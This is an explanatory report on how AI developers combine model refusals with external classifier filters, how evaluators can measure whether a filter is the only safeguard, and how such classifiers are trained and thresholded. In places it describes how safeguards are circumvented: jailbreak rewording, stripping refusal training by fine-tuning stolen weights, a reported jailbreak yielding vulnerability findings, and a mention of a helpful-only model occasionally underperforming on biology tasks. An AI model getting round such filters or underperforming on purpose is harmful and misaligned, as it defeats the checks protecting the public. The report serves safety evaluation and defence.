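# When an external filter is the only safeguard: assessing and governing AI models that rarely refuse

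## Refusals, external filters and the case where the filter stands alone

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person commit a serious crime. Companies that offer these models to the public have two main ways to prevent that. They can train or instruct the model itself to decline harmful requests; each such response is called a refusal. They can also put an external filter around the model, a separate system that screens users' messages, the model's replies, or both, and can block them. The filter uses a component called a classifier to score a text as allowed or harmful.

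Developers commonly use both refusals and external filters, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some models, however, rarely refuse harmful requests in a particular area. When the public can use one of these permissive models, preventing misuse depends largely on the filter. The developer's safety staff have to judge before release whether the filter is adequate. Outside evaluators, regulators and businesses that build on the model have to make the same judgement after release.

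### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone signs up for an AI service and asks it to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a fully equipped service, something could stop the request at any of five points.

The account check comes before anyone looks at the text. A provider can ask for proof of identity, compare the user's location with sanctions lists, or keep its strongest version for vetted organisations. This check turns away banned or unvetted customers whatever they ask, but it can't show what an admitted customer will ask. It also depends on the quality of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum points to stolen identities, disguised locations and sanctions lists that match the real threats poorly. Anthropic met a similar limit in June 2026, when a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable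 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Next, the input filter examines the request. Simple filters look for keywords, while more elaborate ones use a second language model to judge what the text means. The filter should block a blunt request for ransomware. The service can then return an error or use fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. Because an input filter runs before the model answers, it can miss an innocent-looking question that has a dangerous answer. Intent is also hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity "very difficult", because an attacker and the engineer who repairs the flaw may ask the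 same thing.

If the request gets through, a model with refusal training may decline it outright or give a partial answer, such as explaining how to protect a network against ransomware but leaving out the working code. Developers call the training for such partial answers "safe completion". Unlike a filter that looks at single messages, the model can take the whole conversation into account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, each presented as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones had already put together, whereas a permissive model would have kept answering.

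The output filter scores the response. Some classifiers do this while the model is still writing, so the service can cut the answer off partway. This stage can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. It requires extra computing and adds some delay before the user sees anything.

The last stage is review after the event. Software scans many conversations for suspicious patterns, and people read some of what it flags. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review content when the automated classification is too uncertain. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. Reviewers can close an account, pass the case to the police or report a gap in the filter. They cannot retrieve the ransomware from someone who already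 has it, so this stage helps mainly against the next attempt and against crimes that take a long time to prepare.

Users can easily confuse a refusal by the model with a filter block, which is a request or response that the external filter has stopped. Anthropic's wording adds to the confusion, because when Fable 5's classifiers stop a request sent through the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), the response includes a reason for the "refusal", even though the model has declined nothing. An evaluator who counts unanswered requests from outside can therefore overestimate how often the model itself refuses.

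### Why refusal travels with the model and a filter does not

A model trained only to predict text has broad abilities but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse in a later phase, post-training, for which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of the behaviour they want, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses to the same question, and developers turn their preferences into a reward signal that the model is trained to maximise. The third method, which includes Anthropic's "constitutional AI" and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", replaces most of the human judges with an AI system that applies written principles. Developers usually combine these methods.

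Whichever method they use, training a model to refuse changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Any copy of the weights therefore includes the refusal training, whether it is on another company's cloud, a customer's own servers or a thief's disk. But as the Frontier Model Forum notes, this training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place. Anyone who can retrain the weights can remove the refusal, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples.

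Refusals that come from instructions are different because the instructions stay with the service. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. It dealt with this largely by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that claude.ai puts before every conversation. A company that uses the same model with its own prompt does not get that improvement.

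An external filter is part of the service rather than the model. Anthropic's filter settings differ between products and change on a different schedule from its models, so a test of the filtered system holds only for one product on one date. Anthropic accordingly labels its Fable 5 results a snapshot of early June 2026. A copy of the weights does not include the filter, so Anthropic treats theft of the weights as a way a determined and well-resourced state might gain access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards.

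This report counts a linear probe as part of the filter, even though it is closely tied to the model. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers generally have to retrain the probe for each new version of the model, but it alters none of the model's weights, and the operator can switch it off without changing how the model would have answered. The cyber filter on Fable 5 starts with such a probe. A business that reaches a model only through an API never sees the activations, so it cannot build a probe and has to filter the text instead.

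### Capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention

The Forum sorts safeguards into five types, and three of them bear directly on what comes out of the model.

Capability limitation is the attempt to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Developers can remove documents from the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. But a model without knowledge of dangerous pathogens is also a poor assistant for vaccine research. Models may also infer the missing knowledge from what remains, and users can supply it in the prompt or through further training. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that developers do not widely use unlearning or similar methods in cybersecurity and that these methods are still largely experimental.

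Behavioural alignment methods, such as refusal training and safe completion, change how a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge.

Detection and intervention covers monitoring traffic automatically and acting when the monitor finds something, by blocking or altering a response, ending the session, or calling in a human reviewer. External filters are the main example.

The remaining two types are access control and ecosystem measures. Access control consists of the account check and limits on which outside systems the model may use. Ecosystem measures help other people defend themselves, including firms that make DNA to order and screen those orders for dangerous sequences.

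When a permissive model behind a filter answers a request, detection is the only safeguard left, because the developer has neither removed the dangerous ability nor effectively trained the model to withhold it.

### What it means for the filter to stand alone

An external filter stands alone in an area if, without it, the model would give users real help with most harmful requests in that area. A weak model may agree to write ransomware but produce a program that does not run, in which case the public is safe mainly because the model lacks the skill. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the unfiltered model complies with harmful requests and whether it can carry them out.

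The definition excludes account checks and later review. Both are useful, but this user has already passed the account checks, and the review happens after the model has answered.

The extent to which a filter stands alone is a matter of degree. In a made-up example, two models each receive a thousand harmful requests with the filter off. One refuses 950 and answers 50, while the other refuses 100 and answers 900. As long as the filter works well, the two services may look equally safe. If it fails for an afternoon, the permissive model gives eighteen times as many harmful answers. The word "most" in the definition sets a convenient threshold at half, but there is no important difference between a model that answers 45% of harmful requests and one that answers 55%.

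The figure also depends on how people ask. A model that reliably declines a plain request may comply when someone reworks it, and an input that gets past safeguards this way is called a jailbreak. A model that refuses ordinary users can therefore still comply with a skilled attacker, which leaves the filter as the only safeguard against that attacker.

A product's safeguards can also differ by area. The same product might refuse most requests about biological weapons, answer most requests about breaking into computers, and have a filter that covers both but does not cover fraud. Companies also define the areas differently. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of company thresholds shows that Meta's safety framework counts large-scale fraud and scams as a cyber risk, whereas Amazon's and Anthropic's cyber thresholds concern software vulnerabilities and attacks on computer systems. A filter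 that "covers cyber" can therefore cover different kinds of requests at different companies. An assessor has to write down which requests belong to an area before asking which safeguards cover it.

### Three arrangements

The most common arrangement is a model that refuses some requests, placed behind an external filter. Each safeguard can catch some of what the other misses if they do not fail on the same requests. This is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm.

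When a permissive model sits behind an external filter, the filter is the only safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that monitoring may substitute for refusals as well as complement them, because an outright refusal may push malicious users to vary their approach and make their misuse harder to detect. This reasoning supports monitoring users without alerting them, but a filter that visibly blocks a request alerts the user just as a refusal does.

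Developers accept permissive models because they are more useful. Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it decline legitimate ones too, such as medical questions. Developers can also change a filter without retraining the model, as Anthropic did within weeks in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Completely permissive models are rare even in the laboratory. For some tests, Anthropic makes a "helpful-only" version of a model by removing or reducing the training against harmful answers. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

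In the third arrangement, the developer publishes the weights of a permissive model, and anyone may download and run them. Each host, whether a company or a person running the model at home, then decides whether to add a filter. Filters are easy to get, since Meta and Google both publish classifiers for the purpose, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Whether "the model" has a filter therefore has no single answer, because it differs from host to host. A user also doesn't need to attack a filter to avoid it, since they can go to a host that has none.

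### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and work on developing frontier AI models. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who defend important software, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also announced a third setting for selected biology researchers, in which the biology and chemistry safeguards are off and the cyber safeguards stay on. Giving vetted users a version with some of the safeguards removed is called trusted access. All three settings use the same model weights and differ in the service around the model.

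When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The main API blocks the exchange unless the customer has chosen this fallback.

For openly malicious requests, the model's own refusals help the classifiers limit what the public can get from Mythos 5, so the filter does not stand alone by the definition above. Anthropic lists training the model to decline among Fable 5's defences, alongside the classifiers and the later analysis of misuse. In a test on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Mythos 5 refused about 90% of the malicious requests without any added safeguards.

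Mythos 5 appears to refuse few dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve attack or defence. In the same test, it helped with more than 99% of requests that were either dual-use or harmless, though the published figure does not separate the two. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many dual-use requests, including searches for software vulnerabilities. They account for nearly all of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this part of cybersecurity, which is where Fable 5 comes closest to a system whose filter stands alone. Fraud, by contrast, is not listed among the subjects of the new classifiers, so protection against requests for scam letters depends on the model's own training and whatever older safeguards Anthropic has in place.

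Fable 5.1, which followed in September 2026, keeps the same approach. Anthropic says the model's classifiers still block some harmless uses as a precaution, but raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

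## Finding out whether the filter is the only safeguard

The direct way to learn what a filter contributes is to send the same requests to the model without the filter and to the complete service, then compare the results. The company that runs the service can do this at any time, but outsiders usually can't. Much of the public evidence comes from outsiders who saw only the filtered service, so it takes some arithmetic to estimate from their figures how the model itself behaves.

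### Running the same requests with the filter off and on

The evaluator picks one area, such as biological weapons, and collects two sets of requests about it. The harmful set contains requests that no member of the public should get help with. The harmless set contains legitimate requests from the same field, including some that sound alarming. Without the harmless set, a service that never answered anything would get a perfect score.

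The two runs should use the same model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning settings, so that only the filter changes. A helpful-only version can't replace the production model in this test, because its developer has removed or weakened the refusals that the test should count. The run without the filter produces real harmful answers, so it should take place in a closed environment where few people can read the output.

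A model's responses to the same request vary, so each request needs several runs. The evaluator then sorts every response. Most mistakes happen during sorting, because several different events look alike to a user.

| What comes back | How to count it |
|---|---|
| An error or status code that names a safety block | Filter block |
| A fixed safety message, identical each time | Probably a filter block; confirm it in the service's logs |
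| An answer from a different, weaker model | Filter block with fallback |
| An answer that stops partway with a safety notice | Filter block; keep the part that the user received |
| A reply in which the model declines | Refusal |
| General remarks in place of what the user asked for | Refusal, with a note that it was indirect |
| The requested substance with warnings attached | Answer |
| A timeout or a crashed tool | Technical failure; leave it out and report how many there were |

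Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests (these numbers are made up). With the filter off, the model refuses 10 and helps with 90. With the filter on, the filter blocks 85. The other 15 reach the model, which refuses two and answers 13. Matching the two runs request by request gives a fuller picture:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses when the filter is off | 8 | 2 | 10 |
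| Model helps when the filter is off | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model helps with 90% of the requests when nothing stops it. If an expert confirms that the help is real, the filter is effectively the only safeguard in this area. The model's refusals add very little, because the filter already blocks eight of the ten requests the model would decline. If all ten had been among the 15 that the filter misses, the service would have given five harmful answers instead of 13, with the same refusal and block rates. So an evaluator should keep the results for each request as well as the totals.

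For each set, the evaluator should report the share of requests that the model refuses with the filter off and the share that the filter blocks when it is on. For the harmless set, the two rates show which safeguard is turning legitimate users away.

### What a filter block hides

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) counted blocks and refusals separately, but only with the filters on. The benchmark, published in July 2026, is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Each model ran inside a harness such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, software that gives the model tools and passes back the results.

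Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. The 61 routine ones come from published research. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step in developing antivenom. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard. In one, a user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is toxic. The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and harness, running each combination three times on every task, for a total of 5,136 runs. They identified filter blocks by each company's markers, such as a fixed phrase from OpenAI or a status code from Anthropic, and used another model to check the remaining transcripts for refusals.

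The 16 combinations blocked or refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus models were the strictest on both kinds of task. In most combinations, the filter blocked more tasks than the model refused. Nearly every combination blocked or refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the dangerous ones.

Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which the routine tasks contain and the red-team tasks avoid. They point out that combinations that were strict on one set of tasks also tended to be strict on the other (a correlation of 0.91). That correlation is weak evidence, since a well-informed but cautious filter could produce it too. The higher rate on legitimate work is better evidence. But the red-team tasks deliberately hide the danger in data files, so the low rates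 on them don't show how the same services would handle a plain request for a weapon. Some services may also reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues use those tasks to measure how strict a service is, and leave the right level of strictness to its developer.

Wintermute and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can make the model behind the filter seem to refuse less often than it does. On routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% and the model refused 4%, but both figures are percentages of all attempts, including those that never reached the model. Of every 100 attempts, 60 reached the model, and it refused four of those 60, or about 6.7%.

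Even this figure needs a small correction, because the team counted runs that failed and left no usable result as not blocked. About a tenth of all runs in the study failed this way. If GPT-5.5's runs failed at the average rate, about ten of the 60 attempts gave it no chance to refuse, and the rate becomes four in 50, or 8%.

The refusal rate with the filter off could be quite different again, because nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have done with the 40 blocked attempts. The rate would be 4% if the model had accepted them all and 44% if it had refused them all. The estimate of 6.7% holds only if the blocked tasks resemble the others. They probably don't, since a filter blocks the tasks that look most dangerous, and a model trained to refuse may well refuse the same ones.

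The same reasoning works for any filtered service. If the filter blocks a share *B* of all requests and the model refuses a share *M* of all requests, then the model's refusal rate with the filter off lies between *M* and *M* + *B*. The width of this range is *B*, so the more requests the filter blocks, the less an outsider can learn about the model. In the made-up example above, the model would refuse 10% of harmful requests with the filter off, but an outsider who saw 85 blocks and two refusals could say only that the rate was between 2% and 87%.

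Asking the model what it would refuse doesn't solve the problem. Wintermute and colleagues also had the agents judge whether each task should be accepted, without doing it. GPT-5.5, running in a harness called PI, rejected 20% of the routine tasks, and the filter blocked another 40%. GPT-5.5 therefore rejected a third of the tasks that reached it, compared with roughly one in fifteen when it was told to do the work. The change was smaller on the red-team tasks, where GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% when judging and 13% when working. The team calls the red-team figures preliminary because the filters left so few runs to examine.

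### Blocks and refusals, model by model

A related benchmark from LatchBio, the biology software company where several of the same researchers work, gives exact counts for newer models. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *BioSecBench-Function*, set 111 tasks in which an agent interprets real laboratory data, for instance to decide whether a virus variant escapes an antibody. They were testing skill, and the tasks come from published studies, though some of those studies are dual-use. They ran 22 combinations of model and harness three times on each task. Adding up their counts for each model gives the following:

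| Model | Runs | Filter blocks | Refusals by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 666 | 218 (33%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 666 | 212 (32%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 999 | 143 (14%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 666 | 229 (34%) | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 666 | 207 (31%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 666 | 190 (29%) | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 666 | 206 (31%) | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 666 | 29 (4%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 333 | 9 (3%) | 0 |
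| Grok 4.6 | 999 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 333 | 0 | 0 |

Of 7,326 runs, the filters blocked 1,443 and the models refused 15. The Claude models attempted all 1,758 tasks that Anthropic's filter let through. If a biologist complains that Claude "refuses" this kind of work, the filter is therefore almost certainly the cause, and Anthropic would have to change it to help.

Near-zero refusals on legitimate laboratory analysis don't show that these models are permissive, because a model with good judgement should also attempt that work. Finding out whether they would help with a weapon requires sending them harmful requests with the filter off.

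How often the filter blocked the model also varied by harness. Anthropic's filter blocked Claude Opus 5 in 57 of 333 runs in Claude Code, 55 in PI, and only 31 in Mini-SWE-Agent, though the tasks and model were the same. Each harness adds its own instructions to a task and passes tool results back in its own way, which may explain the gap, but Wang and colleagues don't investigate the cause. An evaluator should at least use the harness that customers use.

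The zeros for Grok leave out some blocks by xAI's filter. The filter sometimes blocked a single tool call and let the agent carry on, and Wang and colleagues didn't count a block as a refusal if the run continued to an answer. So xAI does filter these models, but the filter never ended a run on these tasks. LatchBio found a similar pattern on the red-team tasks with a later version of Grok 4.6. By xAI's count, that version turned away 59.2% of the tasks, nearly always because the model itself refused.

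### A filter that arrived between two tests

In July 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a much broader comparison, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). *BioTIER* put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions. A service for the general public should refuse 398 of them, of which 249 concern the most dangerous topics and 149 concern dual-use research that a verified scientist might have good reason to ask about. The other 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects. Each model got each question ten times, as a single message with no tools.

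The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 questions. Among models with public weights, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%. The models differed much less on the harmless questions. Most answered more than 98% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%.

Marshall and colleagues count both filter blocks and refusals as correct handling. That makes sense for comparing services, since the user gets no help either way, but it means that Sonnet 4.6's 96.4% measures the model and its filter together. Comparing two other Claude models gives a rough idea of how much the filter may contribute. Claude Opus 4 turned away just over 90% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, turned away 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter protections, including classifiers, that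 Anthropic reserves for its most capable models. But some of the gap could also come from differences in how the two models were trained.

Tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro come closer to a real comparison of filter off and filter on, although the comparison was unplanned. When SecureBio first tested it in spring 2026, the service rejected 45.5% of the 398 questions, and all of those rejections were refusals by the model. On 2 July, the researchers sent the same questions again and graded the responses in the same way. The service rejected 73.5%, and almost all of those rejections were filter blocks. The share of harmless questions that it answered hardly changed.

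SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary for general readers, calls this an "almost 30% increase". The increase is 28 percentage points, or about 62% of Gemini's starting figure.

Gemini may well still have been refusing questions in July, with its refusals hidden behind the filter's blocks. If Google changed nothing but the filter between the two tests, which outsiders can't confirm, the earlier test shows how the model behaves without the filter: it refuses 45.5% of the questions and answers 54.5%. Since it answers just over half, the filter would be the only safeguard on these questions by the definition used here, provided the answers are real help. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or useful, and they warn that their scores put an upper limit on what a user could obtain but don't measure how much it would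 help.

Two of the other three models that SecureBio retested got worse. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. Both drops happened within a few months and under unchanged product names, so a business that relies on a service needs to repeat the test on a schedule.

### Areas, languages and agents

An average over a whole area can hide a topic with hardly any protection. In *BioTIER*, which has 398 questions, a single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions that each of the four best-performing models answered when it should have refused. Marshall and colleagues do not name the topic, for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. An evaluator therefore needs enough questions on each topic to notice when a model answers all of them.

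Developers need to test other languages separately, because refusal training and classifiers both learn from examples, and a developer may have far fewer examples in Swahili than in English. The two safeguards could weaken by different amounts, so a filter that is one of two safeguards in English might be the only one in another language. *BioTIER* doesn't cover multilingual prompts, long conversations or jailbreaks, so a developer that sells worldwide can't assume its results apply to all its customers.

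Models used as agents need a separate measurement too. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20, published in April 2026, reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat and 0.30 on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents that use tools. Because the rates are rounded to two decimals, they mean fewer than one violation in 200 chat requests and about 30 in 100 agent tasks. A customer who read only the chat figure before connecting Grok 4.20 to email and a web browser would greatly underestimate the risk of it carrying out malicious tasks.

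The two tests use different requests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tools alone. In an agent's task, the harm may also emerge over many steps that each look ordinary. But the gap is large enough to justify repeating the filter-off and filter-on comparison for agents, with the tools that customers will connect. The record of each run needs to show whether the agent finished the harmful task and whether any steps were blocked, since the agent may carry on after a blocked step.

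### Checking a developer's figures against outside tests

SecureBio's results also seem to conflict with the zero for chat. In the first round of *BioTIER*, Grok 4.20 gave a substantive answer to about 20% of the questions that a public service should turn away. In July it answered 32%. These figures don't prove the model card wrong, because xAI and SecureBio used different questions, and SecureBio's set includes the 149 on dual-use research, which a developer could reasonably decide to allow. Much of the disagreement may be about which requests count as harmful, and the assessor has to settle that before comparing rates.

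A violation rate also doesn't show which safeguard prevented violations. A rate of zero could mean that the model refused everything, the filter blocked everything, or each stopped some of it. Anyone relying on the rate should ask whether the filter was running during the test.

The answer can change quickly, as it did for Grok 4, an earlier model. After xAI released it in July 2025, outside testers reported that it refused few harmful requests. xAI then added simple filters. The early testers had seen something close to the model on its own, while later testers saw it with the filters. A later tester who found dangerous requests blocked could easily have thought the model itself was refusing them.

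Anthropic's separate cybersecurity figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 avoid this confusion because they give results for the same weights with and without the classifiers.

### What an outsider can and cannot conclude

Even without testing the model with the filter off, an outsider can be certain that the whole service has failed whenever a harmful answer arrives. The filter let the request and the reply through, and the model didn't refuse. The outsider can report this failure without any inside information.

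The limits worked out above sometimes also show whether the model is permissive. If blocks and refusals together cover less than half of the harmful requests, the model on its own must answer more than half, even if it would have refused everything the filter blocked. One combination that Wintermute and colleagues tested turned away only 1% of the red-team tasks, so its model can't be refusing more than about 1% of them, however its filter works. The model may have failed to detect the hidden hazard, but the user gets an attempt at the task either way. If the model itself refuses more than half of all harmful requests while the filter is running, the filter isn't the only safeguard for those requests.

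An outsider can't tell whether the filter is the only safeguard when a service falls between these two cases, as the best-protected services usually do. Suppose a service turns away 95% of harmful requests, and its filter blocks nearly all of these. The model behind it might refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and sending more requests of the same kind won't narrow the range. If the service doesn't mark which rejections came from the filter, the outsider knows even less, because only the total is visible.

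Comparing a model's behavior with and without a filter, or under different filter settings, can provide indirect evidence. A developer may add or change a filter between two tests, as Google did. It may also sell the same weights under different filter settings, or publish them so that anyone can run the model without a filter. These comparisons can mislead because the model, system prompt or harness may also differ, but they are better than guessing from the filtered service.

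An evaluator who can't get the filter switched off can ask the developer to run the evaluator's requests without it and send back the counts, along with the model version, the date and the number of failed runs. The developer needn't hand over the harmful answers. The evaluator should keep the requests secret until the day of the test, so nobody can prepare the model for them, and should ask to watch at least part of the run, since counts alone are hard to verify. A regulator may be able to insist on this, and a large customer can write it into a contract. A small business will probably have to rely on what the developer publishes. If the developer publishes only filtered results, the business should plan as though the model would answer whatever the filter misses.

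## How an external filter decides what to block

The developer of a filter settles much of what it will miss before any user sends a request. The developer writes a policy that sets out allowed and forbidden content, gathers examples of both, and trains a classifier on them to score new text. A threshold turns each score into a decision to allow or flag the text. When text is flagged, the service takes an action such as returning an error message or using a fallback. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for a filter Anthropic built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

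### The policy and the training examples

Sharma and colleagues call their policy a constitution. It lists rules in plain English, divided into harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless ones include listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may flag the whole subject, and the team found that specifying what is allowed is essential to limiting false alarms.

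A developer can change a filter's policy without changing the model's abilities. Fable 5's filter blocked requests to look for unknown flaws in a program's source code. Anthropic began allowing these requests for everyone with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and later did the same for Fable 5.1. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software, because attackers often have no access to the source code. An evaluator who grades Fable 5.1 by the old policy will count permitted answers as filter misses. Anthropic has published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers do and don't target.

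To turn the constitution into training data, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests in every category, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team expanded the data by translating and rewording examples, adding known jailbreak methods, and having a model invent new attacks. For ordinary harmless text, they used material from contractors rather than customers' conversations. Classifiers trained on more data, or on more kinds of variation, generally caught more attacks.

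Anthropic built the cyber filter for Fable 5.1 a little differently, starting with exchanges that broke its policy and then adding attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

Generated examples let a developer respond quickly to a new danger, because a model can write thousands of them from a new rule. But they also have the same gaps as the policy. If the policy doesn't list a subject, the model writes no examples of it, and the classifier will recognise that subject only if it resembles one that is listed.

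### The score

A classifier gives a text a score, usually an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the text is harmful. An input classifier can score the whole request at once, but an output classifier has to score an answer that the model hasn't finished. Sharma and colleagues built one that gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each score estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, given only the text so far. The service stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

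This makes training awkward, because each example has only one label for the whole text. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and one of them then explains how to make a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because one of the two answers containing it is labelled harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) corrected this in the linear probe they trained for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from Anthropic. In training, each position in the text counted in proportion to its odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. A position that scored 0.9 therefore counted 81 times as much as one that scored 0.1. The shared opening then has almost no effect on training, while a high score in the middle of a harmless answer has a large effect. The team also averaged the log-odds,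 the natural logarithm of the odds, over 16 tokens so that one unusual word couldn't end an answer by itself. Using both changes let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

### The threshold

The table shows seven made-up requests with the scores a cyber classifier might give them. The filter blocks any request that scores at or above the threshold.

| Request | Truly harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
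|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news story about ransomware | No | 0.05 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Restore files from a backup after an attack | No | 0.15 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Repair a known flaw in a program | No | 0.35 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Write ransomware, in vague terms | Yes | 0.45 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Test the user's own server for flaws | No | 0.60 | Allow | Block | Block |
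| Break into a stranger's server | Yes | 0.75 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Write ransomware, in plain terms | Yes | 0.97 | Block | Block | Block |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter raises no false alarms but misses two of the three harmful requests. At 0.5, it misses one and blocks one harmless request. At 0.3, it catches all three but also blocks two of the four harmless requests. No threshold can classify every request correctly without a better classifier, because the vague request for ransomware scores lower than the legitimate server test.

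Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the filter to add at most half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another allowed at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set most of their classifiers to block 0.1% of WildChat.

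This procedure ensures that customers will tolerate the filter, but it sets no limit on the miss rate. When the filter is the only safeguard, an assessor has good reason to decide first how many misses are acceptable, and then check how many harmless requests the filter would block. That filter may block so many that nobody wants the product. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues that prioritized catching attacks blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

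### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic knows that its classifiers make mistakes near the boundary, so it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 creates such a margin. If an attacker finds a wording that lowers every score by 0.1, the only extra request that gets through at the 0.3 threshold is the repair of a known flaw, which gives the attacker nothing dangerous. But if the wording lowers every score by 0.5, the break-in and the vague request for ransomware get through as well. The margin therefore protects against small errors in the score but does little against large ones, such as when the classifier mistakes a harmful request for something ordinary.

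Anthropic draws the same distinction between kinds of jailbreak. A minor one reaches only into the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classes the method Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 as minor. That method got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This supports its view that the attacker gained little, but Anthropic was judging its own product, and the US government had imposed export controls after learning of the report.

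Because of the margin, the filter also blocks some legitimate requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that one of the newsletter's writers asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and was passed to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. The example comes from biology rather than cybersecurity, and it may have been a mistake rather than a deliberate block.

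That difference affects how a developer counts false alarms. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. In that comparison, it defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, so a harmless request that falls inside the margin doesn't count. The block is still a false alarm to the user who sent the request, so a customer comparing filters should ask what share of all harmless requests each one blocks.

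### Errors, fallback and hidden degradation

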